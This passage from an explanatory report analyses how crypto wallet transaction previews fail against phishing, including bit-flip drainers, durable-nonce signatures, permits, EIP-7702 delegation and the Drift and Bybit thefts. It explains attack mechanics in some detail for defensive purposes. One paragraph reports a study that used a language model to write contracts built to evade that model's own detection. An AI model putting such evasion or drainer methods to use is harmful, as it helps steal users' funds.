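TxT goes further than the wallets by also giving its results an expiry rule. A preview expires once a different account sends a transaction to the same contract. In the data, 93 per cent of accounts had never had a result expire within a minute. But this counts accounts, including those of ordinary users, and gives a quiet contract the same weight as a busy exchange. At a popular exchange a preview might expire before Alice had finished reading it. If she retests, and each test independently has a 20 per cent chance of lasting long enough, three tests give her

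1 − (1 − 0.2)³ = 0.488,

or about an even chance of one usable result.

The expiry rule is too strict because it discards a result after any transaction to the same contract, including one that couldn't have affected Alice. It can also miss changes because it tracks only the address to which each transaction is sent. If a thief sent a transaction to a second contract that calls the first, the rule as published wouldn't detect the change. TxT also leaves attacks that manipulate the order of transactions to future work, so it doesn't solve the problem that affected all ten extensions.

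### A warning that disappears

A wallet has to read a request before it can simulate or check it. WalletProbe found that some warnings disappeared when a request was written differently, because the security check no longer recognised it, even though the new version would have had the same effect.

*Bypasses*, published by the security company Blockaid, describes a flaw that affected a wallet Blockaid didn't protect. In the example, a website asks the user to sign a message that gives a thief's address permission to spend tokens. Ethereum addresses normally begin with 0x, with a lowercase x. The wallet displayed a warning when the thief's address was written this way, but not when the x was a capital letter. Blockaid attributes this to an error in how the wallet's security provider parsed the request. The flaw is old and has a fix. Blockaid sells a competing service, so it had an interest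 in choosing a competitor's customer as its example, but the mechanism is plausible and matches WalletProbe's independent finding.

This kind of bug is much easier to repair than the others. The wallet can convert every request to one standard form, then use that form for the check, the display and the signature. If it can't read part of a request, it should refuse to continue or show a warning. Treating a request as safe when the check couldn't be completed is dangerous, because some bypasses described by Blockaid make the simulation fail entirely, leaving the security system with no data to assess.

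### Judging the code without running it

A red pill has no effect on a checker that never runs the contract. In *PhishingHook*, De Rosa, Queyrut and colleagues (2025) tested 16 machine learning models that try to detect phishing contracts using only their compiled code, which is public on the blockchain for every contract. Etherscan, a site for looking up Ethereum data, had labelled about half of the 7,000 contracts in the dataset as phishing.

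The average accuracy was about 90 per cent. One of the simplest methods did best. It counts how often each instruction occurs in the contract and gives the counts to a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. It classified 93.6 per cent of contracts correctly and found 92.8 per cent of the phishing contracts, and 94.2 per cent of the contracts it flagged were phishing. A tool designed to find programming flaws was right 56 per cent of the time, only slightly better than chance. De Rosa and colleagues say this is because phishing exploits people's behaviour, not technical flaws in the code.

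These figures come from a dataset that was half phishing. The Ethereum data behind it looks very different, with 17,455 labelled phishing contracts among about 4 million, or 0.44 per cent. The random forest's results imply that it wrongly flagged about 5.5 per cent of the other contracts. If both error rates stayed the same across all 4 million, the result would be roughly this:

| | Phishing | Other | Total |
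|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16,200 | 221,000 | 237,000 |
| Not flagged | 1,300 | 3,762,000 | 3,763,000 |

Only 16,200 of the 237,000 flagged contracts would be phishing, so about fourteen out of fifteen warnings would be false even though the model is 94 per cent accurate. For even half of the warnings to be right, the model would have to flag only about 0.4 per cent of harmless contracts, instead of 5.5 per cent. Users who get this many false warnings will soon learn to click past them.

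The model might do better in real use than this calculation suggests. Etherscan surely misses some phishing contracts, so some contracts in the "other" column may be mislabelled. Users also don't interact with contracts at random, and wallets can exempt the well-known ones that account for much of their users' activity. The model could be more useful as a second check. Rabby already warns when a user approves a spender whose contract is less than three days old or has no reputation. If one in five contracts with such warning signs were malicious (an invented figure, for illustration), about 81 per cent of the model's warnings would be correct at the same error rates.

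Thieves can also adapt. De Rosa and colleagues trained models on contracts from October 2023 to January 2024 and tested them on contracts from the following nine months. Performance declined only slightly, but those thieves had no particular reason to evade this model. Once a popular wallet used it, they could add harmless instructions until their contracts' instruction counts looked normal. Many phishing contracts are also minimal proxies, tiny contracts that forward every call to a main contract elsewhere. In the standard form, a malicious proxy and a legitimate one have the same instructions and differ only in the address they point to, so counting instructions can't tell them apart. A checker would have to examine the main contract at that address.

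Newer work tries to account for more of a contract's logic. *ScamDetect* (2025), which builds on PhishingHook, treats deliberately disguised code as a main challenge and proposes to analyse the possible paths through a program instead of a list of its instructions. *ContractLens* (2026) reports detecting a token named Lucky Shiba that several other detectors missed. Ordinary holders could sell it at most once, while its owner could exempt chosen addresses and rewrite anyone's balance. A simulation of a holder's first sale could have succeeded, and so might have missed what reading the code revealed.

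Large language models can also read compiled code, but attackers can still hide malicious functions from them. *The Deception Delta* (2026) used Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, to help write contracts meant to deceive that same model. The contracts hid the function that steals the funds among a vault administrator's ordinary powers. The model detected 76 per cent of them. Because these contracts were designed to defeat it, the model may well detect a higher share of ordinary phishing contracts. However, thieves can use the same method to test a contract against a detector before they deploy it.

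## Thefts in which the contract changed after the preview

A red pill depends on the simulator filling in a wrong value. A thief who controls the contract doesn't need one, because they can let the simulation run correctly and then change the contract's stored data before the transaction executes. Programmers call this weakness "time of check to time of use", because something changes between when a program checks it and when the program acts on the result. In f(T, S, E), the thief changes S0 to S1 while T stays the same.

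Blowfish, one of the simulation suppliers in Zengo's test, reported the method in two Solana drainers in February 2024. Scam Sniffer reported it in January 2025, after an Ethereum user lost 143.45 ETH, then worth $460,895. The Solana drainers made the change after the victim signed, but the Ethereum thief made it before, so a wallet that repeated its simulation could have caught only the Ethereum theft.

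### Aqua and Vanish

The Solana drainers were two scripts, Aqua and Vanish. Scammers could buy them on online marketplaces, according to Crypto News Australia's *Scam-as-a-Service on Solana Identified*. The scripts exploit a choice that Solana wallets give dapps. A dapp can ask the wallet to sign and send a transaction, or it can ask the wallet only to sign and then submit the transaction itself. Honest dapps use the second option when, for example, someone else also has to sign.

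Suppose a website offers Alice 2 SOL (Solana's currency), and she already owns 50. The transaction it proposes calls the drainer's program and lists her account among those the program may change. Because Alice signs the transaction, the program can use her authority in any further calls it makes, including one that transfers SOL out of her account. The program chooses between two actions:

```
if stored_bit == 0: send 2 SOL to the user
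else: take the user's SOL
```

The theft then goes like this:

| Step | Event | State |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The wallet simulates the transaction with the bit at 0 and displays +2 SOL | S0 |
| 2 | Alice signs, and the wallet hands the signed transaction to the website | S0 |
| 3 | The thief sends a separate transaction that sets the bit to 1 | S0 becomes S1 |
| 4 | The website submits Alice's transaction, and the program takes her 50 SOL | S1 |

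When Alice signed, her preview was still correct. If the website had submitted her transaction at once, she would have received the 2 SOL.

In what Blowfish called a "bit-flip" attack, the thief changes a bit in the data of their own program, which they are free to do. Some of the press took the name to mean that the thief edits the transaction. Crypto News Australia wrote that "seemingly legitimate transactions can be changed after the fact", and CoinGape's *Solana Faces Security Threat as Blowfish Detects Drainer Risk* describes "modifying the value of bits within encrypted data". Both are wrong, because a Solana transaction isn't encrypted, and its signature depends on every byte of the message, so the network would reject the transaction if the thief altered a single bit of it. crypto.news' *Blowfish exposes new ‘aqua, vanish’ bit-flip drainers on Solana* comes closer, with "a condition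 in on-chain data" that the drainers alter after the user has signed.

Stronger signatures would not have protected Alice, because the network executed exactly the message she signed. They would be the remedy if thieves could edit signed transactions.

### The theft of 143.45 ETH

The Ethereum victim visited a phishing site with a "Claim" button. Scam Sniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* reports that the wallet's simulation showed the victim receiving 0.000…0001 ETH. The thief's servers then changed the contract's state. About 30 seconds later the victim signed, and the transaction emptied the wallet.

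Scam Sniffer doesn't explain how a "claim" could take ether from the person claiming it. Unlike a Solana program, an Ethereum contract can't withdraw ether from an ordinary caller's account. It can keep only what the transaction sends to it, so the victim's transaction must have carried about 143.45 ETH. In the simulation, the contract presumably returned all of it plus a tiny sum, and the wallet displayed the difference.

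That would explain the odd size of the receipt. Zengo's demonstration contract had to own about $30 of WETH to display a tempting profit. This contract could return the victim's own money plus a single wei, the smallest unit of ether (a billionth of a billionth of an ETH). The preview only had to look harmless, because the website had already given the victim a reason to click.

Counting from the moment of the signature, the timeline is:

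| Time | Event | State |
|---|---|---|
| More than 30 seconds before | The wallet simulates the claim and displays a tiny gain | S0 |
| About 30 seconds before | The thief changes the contract's stored data | S0 becomes S1 |
| 0 | The victim signs, with the old preview still on the screen | S1 |
| Soon after | The transaction executes and the contract keeps the 143.45 ETH | S1 |

Ethereum produces a block every 12 seconds, so the new state had been public for two or three blocks when the victim signed. The website proposed the transaction, so the thief could tell when the wallet would start the simulation and could make the change a few seconds later.

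The victim would have had a better chance of avoiding the theft if the wallet had displayed the two movements separately, as 143.45 ETH out and slightly more back in. The outgoing payment is part of T and certain to happen, while the refund depends on the contract. A net figure hides this difference. MetaMask's later practice of repeating a simulation when the ETH change doesn't match the amount in the transaction would apply here, because the transaction sends 143.45 ETH but the simulation shows a small gain.

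The method seems to have been rare at the time. CryptoSlate's *Crypto phishing scams drained $10.25 million in January* (2025) reports Scam Sniffer's totals for the month, in which simulation spoofing accounts for $471,000, or under 5 per cent of the losses. This theft makes up about 98 per cent of that $471,000.

### What sets the length of the gap

The time between preview and execution has three parts:

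gap = r + h + b

Here r is the time from the simulation to the signature, which is mostly the user's reading time. The holding time, h, runs from the signature until somebody submits the transaction, and b is the wait from then until the transaction is included in a block. The thief needs to change the contract during one of these three intervals.

| | Solana drainers | Ethereum theft |
|---|---|---|
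| r, before the signature | a few seconds would do | more than 30 seconds |
| h, before submission | the thief decides | almost none, as the wallet submits |
| b, before execution | usually under a second | about 6 seconds on average for the next block |
| When S0 became S1 | during h | during r |
| Expiry of the signed transaction | 60 to 90 seconds in 2024 | none |

The six-second estimate applies if the transaction arrives at a random moment between two blocks and offers a high enough fee. With a low fee it can wait much longer, because an ordinary Ethereum transaction has no deadline. It carries a sequence number, called a nonce, and stays valid until the account uses that number for another transaction. A draft Ethereum Improvement Proposal would introduce expiring nonces, which give a transaction a deadline. A deadline would stop somebody from executing an old transaction a week later,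 but it would have prevented the theft of the 143.45 ETH only if it was shorter than the time the victim spent reading.

Solana transactions do expire. Each contains a recent blockhash, a fingerprint of a recent block, which Solana's *Transaction Confirmation & Expiration* describes as a timestamp. Validators accept the transaction only while that blockhash is at most 150 blocks old. According to *Solana Multisig Security* (2025) by OtterSec, a company that audits blockchain code, this made a signature valid for 60 to 90 seconds, because Solana's slots, the periods in which a validator can produce a block, then lasted 400 to 600 milliseconds.

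The 150-slot limit has shortened to 30 seconds, although many guides still give 80 or 90. Helius' *Agave 4.2* (2026) describes how Solana began cutting its slot time in steps in August 2026, and Solana now lists 200 milliseconds as active on the main network.

Faster slots do little to stop a bit flip. If Alice takes 20 seconds to read the preview, she uses 100 of the 150 slots. The thief has 50 left and needs only two, one to flip the bit and one to submit her transaction. Faster slots shorten the thief's deadline in seconds, but they speed up the thief's transactions by the same factor.

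### Signatures that do not expire

Solana offers the durable nonce, which removes the expiry, for users who need more than 30 or even 90 seconds. Its design document, Anza's *Durable Transaction Nonces*, gives the example of custodians, companies that hold other people's assets and need more time to produce a signature. Solana also gives the examples of payments scheduled for later and approvals from people in several time zones.

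It works through a nonce account, a small account on the blockchain that holds a value derived from a past blockhash and names an authority, the key that may replace that value. According to Solana's *Durable Nonces*, the procedure is as follows:

1. The user creates a nonce account and reads its current value.
2. The user builds a transaction with that value in place of the recent blockhash. Its first instruction must be to advance the nonce, i.e. to replace the value with a new one.
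3. The user signs, and so does the authority if that is a different key. Anyone can then store the signed transaction for as long as they like.
4. When somebody submits it, validators find that its blockhash isn't recent, so they compare it with the value in the nonce account. If the two match, they advance the nonce and execute the rest.

The nonce advances when a transaction runs, even if a later instruction fails, so the same transaction can't run twice.

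The nonce authority can also cancel an unsent transaction by advancing the nonce, as tempxyz points out in *Durable Nonces*. This protects Alice only if she is the authority. A drainer could propose a transaction that uses the thief's nonce account, with the thief signing as the authority. Alice's signature would then never expire, and she couldn't cancel it. The thief could leave the bit at 0 until her balance had grown, even for a year, and then flip it. Her only sure protection would be to move her SOL to another account before then.

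Aqua and Vanish did not need a durable nonce, because a minute was long enough. A wallet can easily recognise a durable nonce, because the instruction to advance it must come first in the transaction and the wallet can read it without running anything. Few people have a reason to give a website a signature that never expires, so a wallet could reasonably refuse such requests unless the user had enabled them.

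### The Drift theft

Drift Protocol, an exchange on Solana, lost about $280 million on 1 April 2026 in a theft that used signatures collected in advance. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026), Drift blamed "a novel attack involving durable nonces" that took over the powers of its Security Council.

The council's five members controlled Drift's settings through a multisig, an account that acts only when enough of its members approve. Two approvals were enough. Drift, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), attributes the breach to "unauthorized or misrepresented transaction approvals obtained prior to execution". The security company Cyfrin reports that the thieves met Drift contributors in person and worked with them for six months, apparently to get these approvals.

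Drift dates the preparations to 23 March. Blockaid identifies four nonce accounts, two linked to council members and two to the attacker. Drift then replaced its multisig because the council's membership had changed, so the thieves had to get a new signature. Blockaid dates this to 30 March, while the research firm Four Pillars says the new nonce account was created one day before the attack. Either way, the thieves held a signature for at least about a day, roughly a thousand times as long as an ordinary Solana transaction stayed valid at the time.

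On 1 April Drift's team made a routine test withdrawal. About a minute later the thieves submitted two pre-signed transactions that gave them administrative control of Drift. The transactions were four slots apart according to EtherWorld's *$280M Lost in Drift Protocol Hack* (2026), which is less than two seconds at that month's slot time. According to BlockSec's reconstruction from blockchain data, the thieves then listed a worthless token as collateral, inflated its price, loosened the withdrawal limits and borrowed Drift's valuable assets against the token.

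The thieves would have needed both signatures within the same 60 to 90 seconds if they had used ordinary transactions. Durable nonces let them deceive the two members on different days, then choose a moment when Drift's own staff were making transactions, so that another one might attract less attention.

Unlike in the two wallet thefts, nobody has shown that the Drift council members saw a correct preview that later became false. All of them used cold wallets, which keep the key offline, but Cyfrin says these didn't help because the signers couldn't verify what they were signing. A simulation might not have helped either. If the second transaction approved a proposal that the first one created, a simulation run days earlier would have failed because the proposal didn't exist yet. A transfer of administrative control also moves no balance, so a preview that lists only balance changes wouldn't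 show it.

The method was also not as new as Drift's statement suggests. More than a year earlier, OtterSec had warned that an attacker could collect durable nonce signatures and use them at any later time. It proposed a procedure for a multisig whose members can't trust their screens. The members first check the blockchain for nonce accounts belonging to any signer. One member then signs and submits, and the group waits two minutes and looks for unexpected transactions before the next member signs. If none has appeared by then, any other signature the attacker obtained from that member has expired.

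The waiting period uses the expiry rule cleverly, but OtterSec's sample code checks only for nonce accounts that name the signer as the authority. It would miss an account that names the attacker, who can sign the same transaction as a second party. A team that can trust at least one screen should check the transaction's first instruction instead.

A draft proposal would remove durable nonces from Solana, though not because of theft. EconoTimes' *Solana Draft Would End Durable Nonces No Earlier Than May 5, 2027* (2026) reports that the aim is to simplify the validators' rules, which the proposal links to past bugs and security vulnerabilities. Custodians would still need long-lived signatures, and the proposal lists two programs that could provide them. Wallets would then have to recognise requests for those programs, which may be harder than spotting one fixed instruction. The feature still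 works for now, and Chainstack notes that no removal date is set.

### Repeating the simulation

Scam Sniffer mainly recommends that wallets refresh the simulation at a rate suited to the blockchain's block time, and again before a critical operation. In the formula, refreshing can reduce r almost to zero, but it does not affect h or b.

In the Ethereum case, a new simulation at the click would have shown a loss of 143.45 ETH, because the contract had been in state S1 for about 30 seconds when the victim signed. Refreshing the preview on a timer would probably have worked too, but less reliably. If the wallet refreshes every 12 seconds and the thief changes the contract at a random point between two refreshes, the preview is wrong for six seconds on average. If the victim is equally likely to click at any time in the 30 seconds after the change, the thief succeeds 6 times in 30, or 20 per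 cent of the time.

The wallet needs a rule for what to do when the new result differs. Alice's swap might change from 0.9901 to 0.9842 WETH while she reads, and if the wallet stopped her for every change that small, she would learn to ignore its warnings. But if a gain turns into a loss, the wallet should discard her click and ask again.

A thief can adapt by moving the change from r to b, as in WalletProbe's same-block attack. Refreshing can't prevent that, but it makes the theft harder because the thief has to notice the transaction and change the contract before it executes, all within seconds. The thief of the 143.45 ETH had half a minute to spare. But drainer developers sell automation, so this advantage may not last.

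Refreshing the simulation doesn't stop Aqua or Vanish, because the thief flips the bit only after receiving Alice's signature. However often the wallet repeated the simulation, every result up to and including the moment she clicked would be +2 SOL. The wallet might notice the flip if it kept simulating after she signed, but it can't withdraw a signature. It could try to move her SOL to safety, but the thief can submit her transaction immediately after the flip, so the wallet would almost certainly be too late.

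It would help more if the wallet submitted the transaction itself, without first giving the website a signed copy. The thief would lose h and have only the fraction of a second before execution. But this would break honest dapps that need to add a signature or submit at a particular time, so wallets probably couldn't require it everywhere. Phantom, a popular Solana wallet, instead chose to add a check that runs as part of the transaction.

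### Timestamps, warnings and blocklists

Scam Sniffer also suggests that wallets display the time and block number of each simulation, with a prominent warning once the result passes a certain age. The Ethereum victim's preview was more than 30 seconds old, so a 20-second limit would have triggered the warning. But the warning would also have appeared for everyone else who took more than 20 seconds to read a preview, and wallets should especially avoid annoying users who read carefully. It also wouldn't show whether anything had changed. A wallet that can detect an old preview can run a new one, which is more useful than a warning the user has to interpret.

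Under TxT's rule, a preview expires once another account calls the contract. This would work better than having it expire after a fixed time. The thief in the Ethereum case probably changed the state with such a call, and a wallet could respond by simulating again. Neither kind of expiry would have helped Aqua's victims, who could sign two seconds after a valid simulation.

Blocklists could have stopped either theft, because a wallet can warn the user about a website or contract known to belong to a drainer, whatever the simulation shows. The difficulty is identifying it in time, especially when a drainer uses single-use contracts, as Inferno did. A wallet can partly make up for the delay by treating unknown contracts as risky, particularly when a transaction sends them nearly everything the user owns. Scam Sniffer sells blocklist protection, so it had a commercial reason to recommend it.

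## Signatures that give away control without moving a balance

Drift's thieves took control of the exchange with transactions that moved no tokens, and thieves use the same approach against ordinary wallets. The victim's signature gives the thief some control over the account, which the thief uses in a later transaction without another signature from the victim. A preview that correctly shows every balance change from what the victim signs can still miss the theft, because no balance has changed yet.

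In the earlier notation, the theft involves two transactions:

what the wallet simulates = f(T1, S0, E0), which changes a permission

what takes the money = f(T2, S2, E2), which the thief signs

The transaction that takes the victim's assets (T2) may not exist until a year after the one the victim signs (T1), and the victim's wallet never receives it. An ordinary approval works this way. Thieves can get a similar result from a message signed off-chain, a Solana instruction that changes an account's owner, a feature that attaches contract code to an Ethereum account, or a change to the code behind a shared wallet.

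### Offline permits

ERC-2612, an extension of the ERC-20 token standard, lets a token owner approve a spender with a signed message, called a permit, instead of a transaction. Anyone can submit the permit before its deadline to the token contract, which then sets the allowance, the amount the spender may take. Honest dapps use permits to save the user a transaction and its gas fee.

Suppose a website asks Alice to "verify" her wallet and sends this message for her to sign:

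```
owner: Alice
spender: the thief
value: unlimited
nonce: 7
deadline: 31 December 2027
```

Alice's wallet returns the signature to the website. She pays no gas, and no transaction appears in her wallet's history. The thief's contract then submits the permit to the USDC contract and takes her 5,000 USDC in the same transaction, so she has no time to revoke the allowance before the transfer.

A wallet that simulates only transactions has no transaction to run when Alice signs the permit message, and simulating the permit's submission would leave her balance at 5,000 USDC. The wallet could instead recognise the message as a permit and simulate the worst case. With eth_simulateV1, it can run an equivalent approval from Alice and then a transfer in which the spender takes her whole balance. Before she signs, the wallet would then show her a change of −5,000 USDC.

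A permit's deadline offers less protection than it seems to. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested what various payment signatures enforce, using local copies of contract code from the Base network. If someone submitted a permit in time, the spender could still take tokens after the deadline, and the permit didn't restrict where the spender sent them.

Permit2, a contract from the exchange developer Uniswap, extends signed permissions to other tokens. The user first gives Permit2 an ordinary approval, usually for an unlimited amount. A signed message can then let a named spender take tokens once, up to a limit, and send them anywhere. Unlike an ERC-2612 permit, this permission ends at its deadline. But Alice won't find the thief in her list of token approvals, because the list shows only Permit2, which she approved for a legitimate reason.

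### How long permissions last

An allowance can remain after the account is empty. Sheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Cleanup, Fast Extraction*, express the amount that a spender can take at a given moment as

C = min(A, B),

where A is the allowance and B is the owner's balance. If Alice grants an unlimited allowance while she has no USDC, C is zero. When 3,000 USDC arrives a month later, C rises to 3,000 without another signature. A wallet should therefore warn her about A even when C is zero.

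Sheng and colleagues followed 403 approvals for 30 days after six security incidents. The spenders were legitimate applications with exploitable flaws, not phishing contracts, but a token contract treats both kinds of approval the same way. In the incident at Unibot, a trading service, all 44 owners with an allowance revoked it, half within about 5 hours and 35 minutes and the last after almost 21 hours. During that time, one wallet's owner twice bought back the token they had lost. The new tokens were gone after 60 seconds the first time and 84 seconds the second.

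In a separate case involving Multichain, a service for moving tokens between blockchains, 1.4 WETH arrived in an account and left within the same block. This happened more than 13 days after the disclosure, under an approval granted before it. The account was empty before and after the block, so a monitor that read its balance once per block would have missed the transfer. The purpose of the transfer is unknown, so it may not have been a theft.

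Owners were much slower to act in the other five of the six incidents, clearing only 15 of 253 allowances in the sample within 30 days. The delay is less alarming because developers had closed the faulty function in four of the five. With hindsight, evidence of these fixes would have let a monitoring service stop watching most of the remaining approvals, but the researchers couldn't confirm that any of it was available in time for those decisions. When an approval is phished, there is no honest developer to repair the spender's contract, so the owner has to revoke the approval.

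### New owners for Solana accounts

On Solana, the system program owns the account that holds Alice's SOL, and only the program that owns an account can take SOL out of it. Alice controls her SOL because the system program executes instructions signed with her key. Each type of token she holds is in a separate token account, which records the address allowed to move the tokens.

On Solana, an instruction called Assign gives a user's main account to another program, and SetAuthority can replace the user's address in a token account with someone else's. Suppose a phishing site puts both in one transaction and Alice signs it. Her 50 SOL and 5,000 USDC are still in the same accounts, but the thief's program owns the first account and the thief's address controls the second. Alice still has her private key, but she can't use it to move the money or undo the change.

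The preview depends on how the wallet calculates balance changes. If it compares the amount in each account before and after, it shows no change. If it adds up the token accounts that Alice controls, it shows −5,000 USDC, but the SOL still appears to be hers because it remains at her address. The wallet can reveal both changes by comparing owners as well as amounts. Solana's simulation can return both, so the wallet only has to request and display them.

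Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *SolPhishHunter*, looked for ownership changes and two other phishing methods in the history of 169 Solana accounts that users or a blockchain data site had labelled as phishing. They found 8,058 phishing transactions:

| Method | Transactions | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of account owner | 2,171 | $812,220 | $374 |
| Several transfers in one transaction | 2,438 | $211,894 | $87 |
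| Payment to an address resembling a system account | 3,449 | $75,702 | $22 |

Ownership changes made up 27 per cent of the transactions but 74 per cent of the losses. The comparison is slightly uneven because Li and colleagues counted everything in the accounts that changed hands, whether or not the thief later moved it, but counted only the tokens that moved for the other methods. They also used token prices from the time of the study, which may differ greatly from those on the day of the theft.

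Most of the phishing transactions date from the first half of 2024, and ownership changes became common later than the other methods. Li and colleagues suggest that better wallet security and more cautious users pushed thieves towards less obvious methods, though they can't confirm this from their data. They also found 14 multi-transfer transactions that used a durable nonce, so drainers had adopted signatures that don't expire.

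To check for false alarms, the researchers ran their detector on 274,705 transactions from 200 of Solana's richest accounts. It flagged five, all apparently legitimate ownership changes. That is rare enough that a wallet could interrupt the user whenever an account changed owner. But the detector first discards trades on known markets, which sometimes legitimately change a token account's owner, so a wallet without this filter would raise more false alarms.

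### Code attached to an ordinary account

Ordinary Ethereum accounts had no code until May 2025, when an upgrade introduced EIP-7702. An account's owner can now sign an authorisation that attaches a contract's code to the account. This is called delegation. The account keeps its address, private key and assets. Wallets use delegation to combine several actions in one transaction or to let someone else pay for gas, and MetaMask also uses it to protect users.

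The authorisation contains the number of a blockchain, the contract's address and the current nonce of Alice's account. It has no spending limit or expiry date. Once anyone submits it, Ethereum writes a marker and the contract's address into the account's code field. Any call to Alice's address then runs the contract's code, which can transfer her ETH and tokens as though she had ordered it. The code stays in place until she signs another authorisation to replace or remove it.

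A balance preview shows no change when the delegation takes effect. It could even report that the transaction will fail, which would falsely reassure the user, because the delegation remains in place after a revert. A useful preview would show that the account's code field is about to change, name the contract and warn that the contract will control the account. If the wallet doesn't recognise the contract, it should refuse the delegation by default, since the user can't tell from an address how the code behaves.

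Qi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EIP-7702 Phishing Attack*, tested malicious delegation on a local network modified to imitate it. The victim's account held 10,000 test ETH and 2,000 tokens. When the victim sent 0.1 ETH to their own address, the attached code took the tokens and all but a trace of the ETH. The researchers then called the address from the attacker's account to take the rest. When a contract later sent the victim 0.1 ETH, the attached code immediately forwarded it to the attacker.

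The code runs only when something calls the victim's own address, so the paper's claim that any transaction the victim sends would trigger the theft is too broad. This makes little difference in practice, because the thief can make that call at any time.

An authorisation can also specify chain number zero, which makes it valid on every network that supports the feature, provided the account's nonce there matches the one in the authorisation. Qi and colleagues used one such signature to empty the same address on three local networks, where the account's nonce was zero on all three. If Alice has sent 41 transactions on Ethereum and 6 on Base, an authorisation for nonce 41 works on Ethereum now, and a thief could keep it to use on Base if her nonce there reaches 41.

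It is less clear how often websites can obtain such a signature. Qi and colleagues describe disguising the request as a login message, but the data for an authorisation begins with a special byte, so a signature on an ordinary text message won't work as one. The wallet must offer to sign authorisations, so it can identify the request. Qi and colleagues also assert that wallets usually don't display a transaction's list of authorisations, but report no tests of wallets.

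The paper's blockchain data covers more than 150,000 events and 26,000 addresses. Nearly half of the authorisations went to contract families linked to crime. Its other totals are hard to reconcile. One contract supposedly received over 1.2 million authorisations, far more than the number of events in the dataset. The worst-hit victim lost over 3,300 ETH, but the most damaging contract took only a little over 400 ETH.

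*Who Swept My ETH?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with *SolPhishHunter*, made a larger count for Ethereum alone. It found 6.68 million valid delegations in the feature's first ten months. About 70 per cent went to "sweepers", contracts that forward incoming ETH to a thief. If someone sends ETH to an account delegated to a sweeper, their preview can correctly show the payment, but the ETH ends up with the thief.

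Phishing may not account for all of that 70 per cent of delegations, because a thief with a stolen private key can sign an authorisation without the owner, and neither paper separates the two causes. Li and colleagues found only 20,443 transactions in which a sweeper took ETH, or one for every 228 malicious delegations. One collection address received about $2,800 from 194 of them, an average of $14. These figures suggest that thieves automatically attached sweepers to many nearly empty accounts whose keys they already had. However, the count covers only plain ETH payments, so it misses stolen tokens.

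More than 600,000 accounts did not promptly remove or replace a malicious delegation. Removing it helps a phishing victim whose key is still secret. If the thief has the key, they can restore the delegation, so the owner needs a new account.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025), from the security company NCC Group, puts the loss at more than $1.4 billion, probably because of a difference in pricing. The transactions listed in BlockSec's *#2 Bybit Incident* (2026) add up to roughly 515,000 ETH and tokens tied to its value.

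Bybit kept these assets in a multisig made with Safe, a widely used system for shared wallets, and needed three signatures to move them. A Safe wallet is a small contract that holds the assets and stores the address of a second contract, which contains the rules. The small contract runs the second one's code with an instruction called delegatecall, which lets that code change the small contract's stored data. The second contract's address is in the first storage position, slot 0, so anyone who can change slot 0 can replace the rules.

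The theft went like this:

1. The thieves compromised a Safe developer's computer and altered a script on Safe's website. The script targeted Bybit and otherwise let the site work normally.
2. Bybit's signers saw a routine transfer on the website. The script sent their hardware wallets, devices that keep keys offline, a different message to sign.
3. The thieves collected three valid signatures and submitted the transaction. It used delegatecall to run a function in their own contract.
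4. The function had the same name and inputs as a token transfer, with an amount of zero. Its code wrote the "recipient" address into slot 0.
5. That address belonged to a contract with functions for emptying the wallet without any signatures. The thieves called them in five more transactions.

The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports an interim investigation by the security company Sygnia, which traced the attack to Safe's infrastructure and found no compromise of Bybit's. A simulator on Safe's website would not have protected the signers, because the altered script that falsified the display could also have simulated the harmless transfer and shown that result.

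The hardware wallets received the real message, but the signers had no usable preview of its effects. Rivas and colleagues reproduced the genuine and altered requests in MetaMask and on a Trezor hardware wallet. Both wallets labelled the message's fields but showed the call inside it as a long string of letters and digits. The most important difference between the requests was the operation field, which was 0 for an ordinary call in the genuine request and 1 for a delegatecall in the altered one. A 1 didn't prove that a request was malicious, because Bybit had signed a legitimate delegatecall in January.

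A simulator on an uncompromised computer could have helped if the signers had given it the message from their hardware wallets. It would have shown no balance changes, which alone should have made them stop, because they expected to send a large amount of ETH. But if the thieves had waited for a routine change of signers, which also moves no balance, that result would have looked normal. To warn the signers, the simulator would have had to show the change to slot 0, which prestateTracer can return, and explain that it replaced the wallet's rules.

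Rivas and colleagues suggest an independent service that checks transactions against fixed policies and could have refused any delegatecall to an unfamiliar contract. They also recommend simpler shared wallets that can't run arbitrary code this way. BlockSec suggests a waiting period before new rules take effect, which would have given Bybit time to notice the change while its assets were still in the wallet.

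The method had been used before, against the lending service Radiant Capital. According to The Block, its developers saw a familiar Safe page while their hardware wallets signed a transfer of ownership. The thieves used their new control to take $50 million.

### Clear signing

*What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) describes "blind signing", in which users approve requests they don't understand, as a major route for phishing. Clear signing is meant to prevent blind signing by describing the request in words. ERC-7730, a standard proposed by Ledger, defines a common format for these descriptions.

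A contract's developer, or someone else who knows the contract, writes a file that specifies the contract's address and network. For each function or signed message, the file gives a short statement of purpose, labels for the inputs and instructions for displaying them. When a request matches the file, the wallet fills in the values. Alice's permit could then look like this:

```
Allow someone to spend your USDC
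Spender: unknown address
Amount: unlimited
Must be submitted by: 31 December 2027
```

This is much more useful than a blank balance preview if the words are accurate. If the file labelled the date "Valid until", Alice might think the allowance ended then. A thief could also write a file that describes a malicious function as "Claim reward", so wallets need to check who wrote each file and whether anyone has reviewed it.

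The standard doesn't cover all the signatures described here:

| Signature | What the user needs to read | Does ERC-7730 cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | Who may spend how much | Yes |
| Solana ownership change | Who will control the account | No, it describes Ethereum-style requests |
| EIP-7702 authorisation | Which code will control the account | No, it describes contract calls and typed messages |
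| Safe transaction | What the inner call does | Partly, if the inner contract also has a file |

In the Bybit theft, the thieves' contract would have had no reviewed ERC-7730 file. A hardware wallet with a file for Safe could have displayed a clear warning, such as "delegatecall to an unknown contract". A wallet that described functions by name alone might have displayed "transfer 0 tokens" and made the request look harmless. ERC-7730 avoids this mistake by also matching the contract's address.

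A clear description depends only on the transaction T and the file, while a simulation also depends on the state S and the environment E. As a result, the description can't be changed by a red pill or by a thief who flips a bit in the contract's data, but it can't reveal either trick.

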